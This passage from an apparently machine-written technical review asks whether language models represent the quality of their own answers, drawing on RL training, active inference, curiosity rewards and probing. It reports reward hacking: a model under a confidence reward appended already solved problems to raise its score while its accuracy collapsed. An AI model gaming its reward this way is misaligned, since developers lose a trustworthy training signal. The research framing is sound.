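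If the check flags 28 of the 40 wrong attempts and 6 of the 60 right ones, the model redoes 34 problems and gets 17 of them right. With the 54 right attempts it left alone, it ends with 71 right answers. If the check flags 30% of attempts whether they are right or wrong, the model discards 18 right attempts and ends with 57 right answers, fewer than the 60 it had before checking. Training on the final answer would therefore favour a check that separates right attempts from wrong ones, and would discourage doubt unrelated to correctness.

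Xu and colleagues make a related argument, based on the hypothesis that features that are often useful in training tend to get a dedicated place in a neural network's hidden states. Information about whether a partial solution is likely to succeed, and whether the latest step has helped, would be useful throughout a chain of reasoning, so a network might store it this way. This again is a reason to look for the information, but it doesn't show that the information exists.

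A model can learn to avoid and correct mistakes even if the reward doesn't identify them, but it learns slowly. Lambert explains that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model makes a mistake, writes "wait", corrects itself and reaches the right answer, the update raises the probability of the mistake as well as the correction. Over many answers, the mistake should still become less likely, because answers that contain it fail more often. The correction should become more likely, because answers that contain a mistake succeed more often when the model corrects it.

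Training can also reward self-assessment in tasks with several turns. If the reward covers the whole conversation, a model benefits from recognising a weakness in its first reply and repairing it in the second. But outside feedback often reveals the error first. A coding assistant that runs a test and reads "3 tests failed" can learn from that text that its program is faulty. The incentive for a model to assess its own work is strongest when it has to commit to an answer before any feedback arrives, for instance when it decides whether to run the test or report that the job is done.

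What the model learns to notice also depends on who or what assigns the reward. If an automatic check of the final answer assigns it, training rewards the model for detecting mistakes that would make the answer incorrect. A human judge who can't check a dissertation title won't penalize the model for inventing one, but may penalize it heavily for a retraction. Training then rewards the model for predicting the judge's approval, and that prediction could rate a fluent falsehood above an honest correction, much as the preference model behind Claude 2 sometimes did.

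### Critics

Some training methods train a value function, called a critic, alongside the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard reinforcement learning method for language models, uses the critic's predictions to calculate advantages. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the advantage in PPO as the Q-value minus the V-value, the same difference that determines the ideal policy.

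A critic can assign different credit to different parts of an answer. Suppose it estimates a 0.6 chance of success at the start of a solution, 0.2 after a mistake and 0.7 after a correction, and the final answer is right, which earns a reward of 1. In the simplest scheme, the advantage of each stage is the change in the estimate, so the mistake gets −0.4, the correction +0.5 and the rest +0.3. GRPO, with a group mean of 0.6, would give all three stages +0.4 before dividing by the standard deviation. Because the critic's version penalises the mistake and rewards the correction directly, it could teach error correction faster if the estimates are accurate.

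In practice the critic's estimates may be poor. PPO usually combines its successive estimates with the eventual reward, using a setting called λ to control the mix. Setting λ to 1 relies least on the later estimates. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on one of DeepSeek's reasoning models, reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO. One likely reason is that success is hard to predict partway through a long solution, because the model may still find and fix its mistakes.

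Whether a critic affects the language model's hidden states depends on how developers build it. The critic is often a separate network, about the same size as the policy, that learns to represent expected reward. Users never interact with this network, and developers can discard it after training. Its estimates affect the policy only as multipliers in the update. The same is true of a separate reward model, even though it often starts as a copy of the language model with an added linear layer that turns the final hidden state into a score.

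A critic can instead be a small output layer on top of the policy's own layers. It then reads a hidden state h and predicts v = w · h, where w is a list of weights, and training minimises

policy loss + c × (v − R)²,

where R is the reward that the answer eventually earns and c is a constant. If the critic predicts 0.8 and the answer earns 0, the update changes w and also changes the shared layers, so that similar states give a lower prediction next time. This is direct pressure on the language model to represent expected reward, and in a form that a linear probe could read. Developers can remove the pressure by preventing the critic's error from changing the shared layers, in which case the critic is itself no more than a probe. And even with the pressure in place, the part of the model that chooses tokens need not use the result.

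| Method | Critic | What the reward is compared with | Trains the policy's hidden states to predict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a separate critic | Yes | The critic's prediction | No |
| PPO with shared layers | Yes | The critic's prediction | Yes, unless developers block it |
| GRPO | No | The mean of the group | No |
| DPO | No | The other answer's implicit reward | No |

Developers have had practical reasons to drop the critic. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calls it "a second full-size network" and estimates that removing it frees close to half of a training run's memory. Without a critic, however, the estimate of the advantage is noisier. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the noise in GRPO shrinks with the square root of the group size, so halving the noise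 takes four times as many answers. DPO doesn't need a critic either, because a critic learns from the reward model's scores (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025) and DPO has no reward model.

If researchers find a representation of expected success in a model whose developers used only GRPO or DPO, a critic's loss cannot explain it, because neither method trains a critic. The representation would have to come from an earlier stage of training or from an indirect benefit, such as catching mistakes during long reasoning.

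## Self-evidencing: agents that act to confirm their model of themselves

Preference training does not require a model to represent how good its answers are, but a theory of the brain suggests that such a representation might arise anyway. On this theory, brains constantly predict their sensory input and act to make those predictions come true. If a language model worked similarly, and training led it to expect good answers from itself, the mismatch between that expectation and a poor answer could serve as a sign that the answer was poor.

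### Explanations that gain support from what they explain

An explanation is self-evidencing if the thing it explains is also an essential part of the evidence for it. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel described such explanations, and Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* applies the idea to the mind. In one of its examples, someone looks out of a window and sees a footprint in the snow. The best explanation is that a burglar left it, and the footprint is in turn a good reason to believe there was a burglar.

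This circle is harmless until someone doubts the evidence. If a neighbour suggests that hoaxers made the footprint, the person can't answer that a burglar made it, because their belief in the burglar rests on the footprint. They would need independent evidence.

Hohwy argues that the whole brain works by using a model of the world to predict sensory input. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise the model or act to bring the input into line with the prediction. Both make the input fit the model better, and input that fits is evidence for the model. Hohwy also identifies the agent with its model, so an agent that keeps its predictions accurate gathers evidence for its own existence.

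### Free energy

The mathematics comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. Let o be an observation, s its hidden cause and p the agent's model of how causes produce observations. The agent's current belief about the cause is q(s). The free energy is

F = KL[q(s) || p(s | o)] − ln p(o).

The first term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from p(s | o), the belief that Bayes' rule would give. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise.

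The "model evidence", p(o), is how probable the observation was under the agent's model. If two models start out equally plausible and the first gives the observation twice the probability that the second does, Bayes' rule makes the first twice as likely to be right. The second term, −ln p(o), is the surprisal. *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* gives the example of an elephant in an office, which has a very low probability and so a very high surprisal.

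Because the divergence is never negative, F can never be smaller than the surprisal. Friston (2010), in *The free-energy principle*, defines free energy as a quantity that limits surprise in this way. Turning the signs around gives

ln p(o) ≥ −F,

so −F is a floor under the logarithm of the model evidence, and lowering F raises the floor.

Suppose the person at the window puts the probability of a burglar at 0.1 before looking out. A footprint has a probability of 0.9 if there was a burglar and 0.1 if there was not. The model evidence is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the surprisal is 1.71 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Bayes' rule raises the probability of a burglar to 0.5. If the person stays at 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 and F is 2.08. Moving to 0.5 removes the divergence and lowers F to 1.71.

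The surprisal stayed at 1.71, so the person improved their belief without making the footprint any less surprising. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) makes the same point, that an agent that minimises free energy minimises an upper limit on surprise and not, as is commonly claimed in the literature, surprise itself. To lower the surprisal, the agent would have to change its model or get a different observation.

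An agent usually can't calculate the divergence in the formula, because it doesn't have the exact Bayesian belief to compare its own with. But the same quantity can be written as

F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − (average of ln p(o | s) under q),

which uses only the agent's beliefs and its model. The first term, complexity, is how far the agent has moved from its prior belief. The second, accuracy, is how well the new belief explains the observation. For the person who moved to 0.5, complexity is 0.51 and accuracy is −1.20, which again gives 1.71.

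The theory as described so far doesn't give the agent a goal. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024), Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, explains that such an agent would by default just make its surroundings more predictable. The theory therefore adds "fixed priors", expectations that the agent can't revise. Someone who gets cold can't learn to expect a lower body temperature, so the mismatch persists until they act, for instance by putting on a sweater. For the argument about language models to work, "I answer well" would have to be a fixed prior.

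### The loop that language models lack

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, ask how closely language models resemble the agents in this theory, which they call active inference agents. They compare pretraining to perception, with the training tokens as the sensory input that the model learns to predict better. A language model has a slight advantage here because it directly produces the probability of each next token, so pretraining can lower the surprisal itself rather than an upper limit on it.

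Kulveit and colleagues also regard a model's outputs as actions. People follow its plans and publish its text, and some of that text ends up in the training data of later models. But models lack a tight loop from action back to perception. An animal sees its hand move as soon as it moves it, whereas at the time of the paper developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and mostly without feedback from what the last one had done. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the loop by training on published model outputs, on conversations with users or, for the tightest loop, on a continuous stream of both.

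Filan objects that the loop is already closed, because each token the program picks goes back into the model's input. Kulveit agrees that this closes the loop while the model is running, but says it doesn't close the loop in learning. He compares it to a short-term memory that never gets stored.

The fast loop gives a model access to its own answer, so it can find a mistake on rereading, while the slow loop would let it learn which of its answers tend to turn out badly. Reinforcement learning closes part of the slow loop because the model's own answers determine the updates, but the reward only changes the weights and does not appear in the model's input.

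The fast loop also has a defect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a model's output joins its input with nothing to mark it as the model's own. They liken this to a delusion of control, in which people experience their own movements as caused by someone else. If a model invents a dissertation title, the title becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next sentence, so sentences that elaborate on the falsehood become more probable. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests that more recent models may have partly overcome this defect.

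Other active inference researchers, including Giovanni Pezzulo, see a deeper difference. They argue that living things learn their models by acting in the world from the start, which gives them a sense that things matter. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this difference may mostly disappear as the loop tightens. They also predict that models will become more self-aware. They use the analogy of a person whose only sensory input is the feed from dozens of security cameras. This person might struggle to tell which figure on the screens is them, but could find out at once by waving a hand.

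Until then, a model may get its idea of itself from text. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit says that models from other companies have often identified themselves as ChatGPT, presumably because so much online text about chatbots is about ChatGPT. Similarly, a model could come to believe that it answers well from descriptions of helpful assistants rather than from its own record.

### A self and a model of oneself

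An agent can be self-evidencing without having beliefs about itself. In *The self-evidencing agent*, Hohwy explains that "self" refers first to the circle in which a model explains an observation that then supports the model. A self-model is only the part of the whole model that represents causes of observations within the agent. Hohwy and Michael, in *Why should any body have a self?*, similarly describe the self as an inferred model of the hidden inner causes of behaviour. A language model could therefore fit the general theory without having any expectation about the quality of its answers.

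One proposal for finding a self-model in a language model is to look for a "self" feature, a direction in the hidden states that represents the model itself. It should be active when someone asks the model what it is, and also when they ask how to cook an apple pie or what to say to a partner after a quarrel. By this measure, the more consistently the feature is active across such unrelated prompts, the more self-aware the model is.

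On this proposal, a model's goals are beliefs about itself. A model that believes "I am an assistant that gives accurate answers" has the goal of giving accurate answers, because it writes what such an assistant would write. Researchers could look for this goal by checking for a strong connection between the model's "self" feature and a feature for accuracy. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to abandon its usual role, would show that the self-model was weak.

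A feature that is active in every reply might represent something simpler than a self, such as whether the text is in the assistant's part of a chat. To tell the two apart, researchers could change the feature and check whether the model's description of itself and its behaviour change together.

Even if the feature is real, the proposal doesn't directly predict that a model will detect its poor answers. It predicts surprise at prompts unlike those in training, and an unusual question can have an excellent answer. The proposal also implies that a model in use can't be concerned with how any single response turns out, since it has no experience of time from one conversation to the next. It could relate an earlier reply to a later one only within the same conversation.

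### The argument from a violated self-model

The case for self-assessment needs a further argument, which has three steps:

1. Preference training gives a model the expectation that it answers well.
2. A poor answer violates this expectation.
3. The model's hidden states register the violation.

If the self-model gives a good answer a probability of 0.95 and a poor one 0.05, the good answer has a surprisal of −ln 0.95 = 0.05 nats and the poor one has −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats. The poor answer is about 58 times as surprising, which looks like a strong signal.

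Kulveit offers some support for the first step. A language model generates text by predicting it, so training that makes helpful answers more probable also changes what the model predicts a helpful assistant would say. He describes this as an attempt to make some of the model's beliefs fixed. Filan doubts that beliefs instilled this way go very deep, because people have undone the safety training of very large models for under a hundred dollars. Kulveit accepts that they are shallower than human fixed priors, because people build their entire model of the world around needs such as warmth, whereas developers add these beliefs after a language model has learned nearly everything else.

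A shallow expectation could still be violated, so this doesn't defeat the argument. A bigger problem is that a tendency to answer well isn't the same as an expectation about answering well. Imagine a model that gives good answers to a question 95% of the time. It has 1,000 equally likely ways to phrase the good answer, each with a probability of 0.00095, and one way to phrase a poor answer, with a probability of 0.05. Any particular good answer then has a surprisal of 7.0 nats and the poor answer only 3.0, which makes the poor answer the least surprising text the model could write.

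The figure of 0.05 nats for a good answer appears only if the model groups all 1,000 phrasings together as "good", and to do that it must already be able to tell good answers from poor ones. The second step therefore assumes the ability that the argument was supposed to explain. The problem is clearest with a fluent falsehood, such as an invented dissertation title. If each word is a likely continuation of the last, no token is improbable, and the model would have to recognise the title as false before it could be surprised at having written it.

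### How an expectation of success could hide a mistake

Expecting to answer well may even make poor answers harder to recognise. Suppose a model rereads its answer and finds an oddity that is four times as likely in a poor answer as in a good one. If its prior probability of a good answer was 0.95, Bayes' rule raises the probability that this answer is poor from 5% to only 17%. If the model actually answers well only 60% of the time and used that rate as its prior, the same oddity would raise the probability from 40% to 73%. A model that overestimates how often it answers well would therefore be less likely to recognise a poor answer, though more surprised when it did.

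This fits a prediction about people that Kulveit draws from active inference. If the same machinery handles expectations and goals, people should have some trouble separating what they expect from what they wish for. Someone hoping to meet a friend, for example, might mistake a stranger for the friend. A model with a fixed prior that it answers well might similarly read its own poor answer as a good one, which would remove the mismatch as effectively as correcting the answer.

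A model could also remove the mismatch by lowering its expectations of itself. If it answers well 60% of the time but expects 95%, its average surprisal about the quality of its answers is 1.23 nats. Lowering the expectation to 60% cuts this to 0.67 nats. But a poor answer would then have a surprisal of only 0.92 nats, compared with 0.51 for a good one, so the supposed alarm would be much weaker. If the model came to expect failure on some type of question, its good answers would have the higher surprisal.

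The argument is stronger when the model receives feedback after its answer. A coding model that expects its program to work should give a high probability to "all tests passed" and a low one to "3 tests failed". If the second message arrives, its tokens are surprising even if the model hadn't recognised the fault. A user's complaint could have the same effect. This feedback comes from outside the model, like the independent evidence that could settle whether hoaxers made the footprint. Without it, a model that has only its answer and a belief that it answers well is like the person who has only the footprint and the burglar.

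A language model's answer could also conflict with its knowledge, as when it writes "Sydney" and then detects the mistake. But this second-order signal would reflect a mismatch between an answer and a fact, and a language model could detect it just as well without a model of itself.

### Whether the violation would be registered

The third step is also uncertain. In Hohwy's account of the brain, higher levels send predictions down to lower ones, and only the part of the input that those predictions missed travels back up. The error is therefore one of the brain's own signals. A transformer lacks this signal because the training program computes the error outside the network.

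A transformer could still learn to estimate its own surprise. When it processes a token, attention gives it access to hidden states from the previous position, where it was forming its prediction, so it could compare that prediction with the actual token. But nothing in the design forces it to do this, and the resulting estimate would measure how unlikely the token was, so it would be low for a fluent falsehood.

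The theory also fits preference training less well than pretraining. Hohwy values self-evidencing partly because it describes agents that learn without labelled examples or other outside supervision. Pretraining comes close to this, since the text supplies the right answers. Preference training relies on judges' labels, so even a working violation signal might represent predicted disapproval rather than error.

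### Could any result count against it?

Critics have long complained that the free energy principle can accommodate any behaviour. They often ask why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't shut itself in a dark room, where nothing unexpected would happen. *Is prediction error minimization all there is to the mind* argues in reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects, so only a creature that normally lives in dark rooms would find one unsurprising.

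The reply is fair, but it shows why people suspect that the theory can't be proven wrong. If a model flags its poor answers, one can say that it expected to answer well, and if it defends them, that it expected to sound confident. The theory fits both behaviors unless someone establishes the model's expectation beforehand.

Hohwy accepts that observation can't confirm or refute the principle. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which is a way of describing systems rather than a discovery about some of them. Experiments can test "process theories", which use the principle to explain how a particular system, such as a human brain or a machine, works. Hohwy finds the evidence for these theories promising but says "the empirical jury is still out".

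This defence protects the principle but makes it irrelevant here, because a principle that holds for anything that maintains itself can't show whether a language model registers its poor answers. Only a process theory could show that. The argument from a violated self-model is a process theory, so it should make predictions that might fail.

One such prediction concerns what happens when the expectation changes. Researchers could train copies of a model to hold different opinions of their own reliability while leaving their knowledge alone, and check each opinion by asking the copy to forecast its score on a test. They could then give every copy the same right and wrong answers as its own. Under the violated self-model, the difference in surprisal between a poor answer and a good one depends on the expected chance of a good answer:

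| Expected chance of a good answer | Surprisal of a poor answer minus surprisal of a good one |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | +2.9 nats |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −2.9 nats |

A signal of violated expectation should therefore be strong in the confident copy, vanish in the middle one and reverse in the pessimistic one. If a probe instead found a signal that marked wrong answers equally well in all three, the signal would represent the quality of the answer independently of the model's expectations about itself. The same would be true if the signal were just as strong when the model treated the answer as someone else's.

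## Curiosity: agents rewarded for their own prediction errors

A self-evidencing agent acts to avoid surprise, but researchers have also built agents that seek it out. These agents explore because they receive a curiosity reward based on their own prediction errors or on how fast those errors shrink. To calculate the reward, some part of the system has to track how good the agent's predictions are. That seems close to self-assessment, so curiosity is another possible reason for a model to represent the quality of its own answers.

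### A module that predicts errors

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent with a world model, M, which predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. A second module, C, receives the same input as M and estimates how reliable M's prediction will be. In the simplest version, C outputs M's failure rate. If 5 of M's 20 predictions in a situation were wrong, C should output 5/20, or 0.25. C can also estimate the expected size of the error.

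In an earlier design, Schmidhuber had rewarded the agent whenever M's predictions failed. The agent would look for situations that M predicted badly, M would learn from them, and the reward would fade until the agent moved on. But if part of the world is random, M never gets better at predicting it, so the agent keeps being rewarded and stays there. The 1991 design therefore updates M and C after each observation and rewards the agent according to how much M's reliability, as estimated by C, has improved.

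Schmidhuber tested this in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions to the agent were random and others fixed. M's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

The two designs also differ in where the error is estimated. In the 1991 experiment, C was a separate network. In the earlier design, the unit that predicted M's error was part of M's network, and training that unit changed internal representations throughout the network. Developers of language models must also choose whether to make a critic a separate network or part of the model it evaluates.

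*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) later widened the idea from prediction to compression. An observer who knows the pattern in some data can store the data in less space. On this theory, data is interesting while the observer is still learning to compress it better, and its interestingness is "the steepness of the learning curve". The theory therefore counts as uninteresting both white noise, which has no pattern to learn, and a very familiar song, whose patterns the observer already knows.

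### The noisy television

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, went back to rewarding the error itself. Their agent played video games. One network turned each screen s into a list of features, φ(s), and another predicted the features of the next screen, s′, from the current features and the agent's action. The reward was

r = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

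where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale. If η is 1, the predicted features are (1, 2) and the actual ones are (1, 4), the reward is 2. An agent with no other reward got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

Random events are a problem when an agent is rewarded for its prediction errors. The standard example is a television showing white noise. Suppose the noise keeps the agent's prediction error at 1.0, while practice on a learnable task lowers the error from 0.9 to 0.6. If the reward equals the error, the agent earns 1.0 each time it watches the television but only 0.9, and later 0.6, for the task, so it learns to watch television. If the reward equals the fall in error, the agent earns nothing from the television and 0.3 from the task.

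Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, so they changed the features instead. They trained the feature network to infer the agent's action from the screens before and after it. The movement of leaves in a breeze doesn't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the network to encode it, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict it.

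This works only if the agent doesn't cause the randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, and with these features the agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. But the researchers also observed that an agent that causes randomness can reward itself without making progress, and they demonstrated this in a maze containing a television that the agent controlled. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control. A language model is in a similar position, because the program picks its tokens at random. If it were rewarded for surprise alone, it could earn the reward by writing improbable nonsense.

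*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measures progress by training a small network alongside the world model to estimate the error that will remain once learning is over. The reward is the current error minus this estimate. In the television example, the reward for the noise is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. If the task's error can eventually fall to 0.1, the reward for the task is 0.8 at first and 0.5 after practice. In a simulated grid world, this reward produced a more accurate world model than rewarding raw error did.

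Bhaskara and Wang expected the small network to learn faster than the world model, because it only has to learn how hard an event is to predict, not what will happen. A system can therefore estimate its own error well even when it can't produce the right answer. The equivalent for a language model would be to predict that it will tend to get dissertation titles wrong, without being able to produce any of the correct titles.

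### How active inference derives curiosity

Active inference doesn't need a separate curiosity reward. An agent that plans ahead can't calculate the free energy of observations it hasn't made yet, so it compares plans by their expected free energy, G, and prefers the plan with the lowest:

G = −(average of KL[q(s | o) || q(s)]) − (average of ln p(o)).

Both averages are over the observations the plan might lead to. The first is the epistemic term, which measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden causes to change. The second is the pragmatic term. Because p(o) contains the agent's fixed priors, this term is high if the plan leads to observations the agent wants.

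This explains more fully why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't sit in a dark room. Suppose the agent is hungry, there is food behind either the left or the right door, and its fixed priors give a probability of 0.9 to eating and 0.1 to going without. If it stays put, it learns nothing and goes without, so G = 0 − ln 0.1 = 2.30. If it opens one door, it learns where the food is whether or not it chose correctly, and so gains ln 2 = 0.69 nats of information. It also has an even chance of eating, so the pragmatic term is −1.20 and G = −0.69 + 1.20 = 0.51. The agent therefore opens a door. It would do so even if its fixed priors gave eating and going without equal probability, because G would then be 0.69 for staying and 0 for opening a door.

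The epistemic term also deals with the noisy television. Each toss of a coin known to be fair has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, but the result doesn't change the agent's beliefs about anything else, so the information gain is zero. However, an agent would still stay in the dark room if its fixed priors strongly favoured darkness or if it had nothing left to learn.

### Good predictions and good answers

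Curiosity requires an estimate of how good an agent's predictions are, whereas self-assessment requires an estimate of how good its answer is. Predictions can be good when the answer is bad, and vice versa. For example, a model that invents a dissertation title may correctly predict that the user will reply "Thanks!", even though its answer is bad. A model that corrects a popular misconception gives a good answer but may be unable to predict how the user will react.

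Even a prediction about the answer itself can produce the wrong kind of signal. Suppose a coding model predicts whether its program will pass a test:

| Predicted chance of passing | Expected surprisal of the result |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.69 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.33 nats |

An agent rewarded for surprise would expect the most reward from a program with an even chance of working. It would expect equally little from a program that almost certainly works and one that almost certainly fails, but a self-assessment has to tell these two apart. The agent's prediction does tell them apart, but that prediction is already an estimate of expected success, and the curiosity reward doesn't reflect whether the agent expected success or failure.

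An estimate of prediction quality could serve as an estimate of answer quality if the answer is itself a prediction that is later compared with the actual result. Suppose a model is asked what a program will print, answers "42", and then sees the output. Its expected prediction error is the chance that its answer is wrong, so a module like C would be estimating correctness.

Schmidhuber's C receives the situation but not M's prediction, which is enough if M always makes the same prediction in the same situation. But a language model may answer "42" on one run and "41" on the next to the same question. A module that received only the question would give both answers the same score, so it would also need the answer as an input.

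After answering most questions, a language model receives no observation to check the answer against. In preference training it receives only a judge's score. A module that learned to predict that score would be estimating approval, which would in effect make it a reward model or a critic.

An agent that minimizes expected free energy could also treat "my answer is correct" as one of the hidden causes, which would give it a reason to check its work. The expected information gain from a perfectly reliable check is 0.69 nats if the agent gives its answer a 0.5 chance of being correct, but only 0.20 nats if the chance is 0.95. The agent needs those probabilities before it can calculate this gain. Curiosity could therefore lead a model to use a self-assessment, but it doesn't explain where the self-assessment comes from.

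### Curiosity rewards for language models

Researchers have added curiosity rewards to language-model training, mostly to make models explore more varied answers. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduces CD-RLHF, a method meant to counter the loss of variety that usually comes with preference training. It adapts the reward that Pathak and colleagues used. As the model writes, a frozen copy of it processes the same text. A small separate module takes the copy's last-layer hidden state and the token the model has just written, and predicts an encoded version of the next hidden state. The larger the module's error, the larger the bonus added to the reward model's score. The bonus applies only where the token was not the model's most probable choice, which is about 20% of the time.

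When summarising Reddit posts, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with the bonus scored 33% higher on a measure of varied wording than the same model after standard preference training. Its average score from the reward model also rose, from 0.90 to 0.95. Its wording was still less varied than before preference training. When Sun and colleagues extended the bonus to every token, variety barely changed and the reward model's score fell to 0.88. The prediction error measures how unfamiliar a stretch of text is to the small module, so an unusual sentence could earn the same bonus whether it was excellent or terrible.

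Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add curiosity to training on mathematics problems, where an automatic check provides the main reward. Their bonus for an answer is the average surprisal of its tokens:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(token | question and earlier tokens),

where T is the number of tokens. A cap keeps the bonus to a fraction of the main reward, so that the model can't profit from improbable nonsense. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and the cap is 0.5. The totals for confident answers (B = 0.1) and hesitant ones (B = 0.4) are then:

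| | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Wrong | −0.9 | −0.6 |

Confident wrong answers score lowest, so the bonus discourages the errors that are hardest to detect from a model's probabilities. A small Qwen model trained with the bonus averaged 50.6% accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.2% with GRPO alone. Keeping the bonus at full strength throughout training brought no overall gain. The best schedule kept it strong early in training and then removed it abruptly.

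Dai and colleagues also found that ordinary GRPO causes what they call calibration collapse. Early in training, the model gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. This gap then shrank and eventually vanished, but it persisted when training included the bonus. Training on correctness alone can therefore erase a first-order signal of correctness while making the model more accurate.

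A second version of CDE uses a critic with several output heads, each trained on a different sample of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of their value estimates, and it was larger for questions unlike those in training. With 16 heads, average accuracy was 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for standard PPO. Of these methods, this one is closest to Schmidhuber's C because the bonus estimates the reliability of another estimate, but that also means it doesn't measure answer quality. If all 16 heads give a solution similarly low values, the bonus is close to zero.

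### Rewarding confidence instead

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) describes RLSF, a method that does the opposite and rewards a model for confident answers. A frozen model writes ten answers to each question. RLSF finds the tokens that state the final answer and, at each of their positions, measures the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, and 0.4 and 0.35 give 0.05. RLSF ranks the ten answers by their average gap and uses the ranking in place of human judgements in otherwise standard preference training.

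Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, improved from 54% to 61% on a test of common sense, although the training used no correct answers. Its calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 25% to 20%. Using DPO instead, on the same kind of ranking, raised accuracy to 60% but increased the calibration error to 31%. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that if a model is confidently wrong because it lacks a fact, RLSF may reinforce the error.

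Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses confidence as the only reward in GRPO. It measures "self-certainty", the average divergence between a uniform distribution U and the model's probabilities for the next token:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL[U || p].

If the vocabulary had only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems without their solutions improved from 54% to 61% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 64% for GRPO training with the correct answers. When Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards for comparison, training collapsed.

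A reward for confidence can raise accuracy in this way only if the model is already more confident, on average, in its better answers. These experiments are therefore evidence that the models' probabilities contained information about correctness before training. That information is first-order, though, and the reward is the same for a confident error as for a confident correct answer.

Over longer training, this weakness can ruin the model. Zhao and colleagues found that when a frozen copy of the model calculated the scores, the model learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. They reported stable training when they updated the scorer along with the model. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the updated scorer could also fail when other models were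 trained with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, the self-certainty of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy fell from 73% to zero.

In one example, the model had to list the divisors of a number. It calculated that 284/2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and verified the divisors without including 142. Its self-certainty was higher than at the best point in training. The repeated checks didn't catch the mistake, though they looked like self-assessment, and the reward didn't encourage checks that would catch it.

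Lu and colleagues reduced the damage by using the confidence scores more selectively. They sort each answer's tokens by certainty and compare answers at ten levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer earns a reward only if it wins at eight or more levels against at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same question. The same Qwen model's average across 12 benchmarks rose from 39% before this training to 45% at the end. This makes confidence a safer reward, but the method still does not check whether the answer is right.

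### Where the signals come from

| Method | What raises the reward | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| CD-RLHF | Text that is hard to predict | A separate module that reads a frozen copy's hidden states |
| CDE, answer bonus | Improbable tokens | The model's output probabilities |
| CDE, critic bonus | Disagreement about value | The critic's output heads |
| RLSF | A clear favourite among possible answer tokens | A frozen model's output probabilities, which train a reward model |
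| Intuitor | Confident next-token probabilities | The model's output probabilities |

None of these methods reads a self-assessment from the hidden states of the model being trained. CD-RLHF comes closest, but it uses the hidden states of a frozen copy, and it measures novelty. The training program calculates each signal outside the model, so the model doesn't need to represent it, just as it doesn't need to represent an ordinary reward.

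Ordinary preference training doesn't include a curiosity reward. Its penalty for drift uses the model's own probabilities, but only to compare them with those of the frozen copy. Pretraining reduces the model's prediction error, but only on text that developers choose. A curious agent needs an estimate of its own error to decide where to explore, and a language model doesn't make that decision in either stage of training.

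## Reading answer quality from a model's activations

These theories leave open whether a language model represents the quality of its answers, but probes can look for such a representation directly. Researchers have tried to predict correctness from hidden states after the question, during the reasoning and once the answer is complete. Their probes usually do better than chance, but much of the signal they detect may be the difficulty of the question.

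### Before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, took the hidden state at the last token of a question and tried to predict whether the coming answer would be correct. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for questions it answered correctly, did the same for questions it got wrong, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gives a direction w, and the score of a new hidden state h is

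score = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖,

where m is the midpoint between the two averages. They found the direction on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to five other sets. One baseline was the confidence the model stated when asked. The other was a classifier that had access only to the question, encoded as a vector by a separate OpenAI model. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| Questions | Number | Direction | Question text only | Stated confidence |
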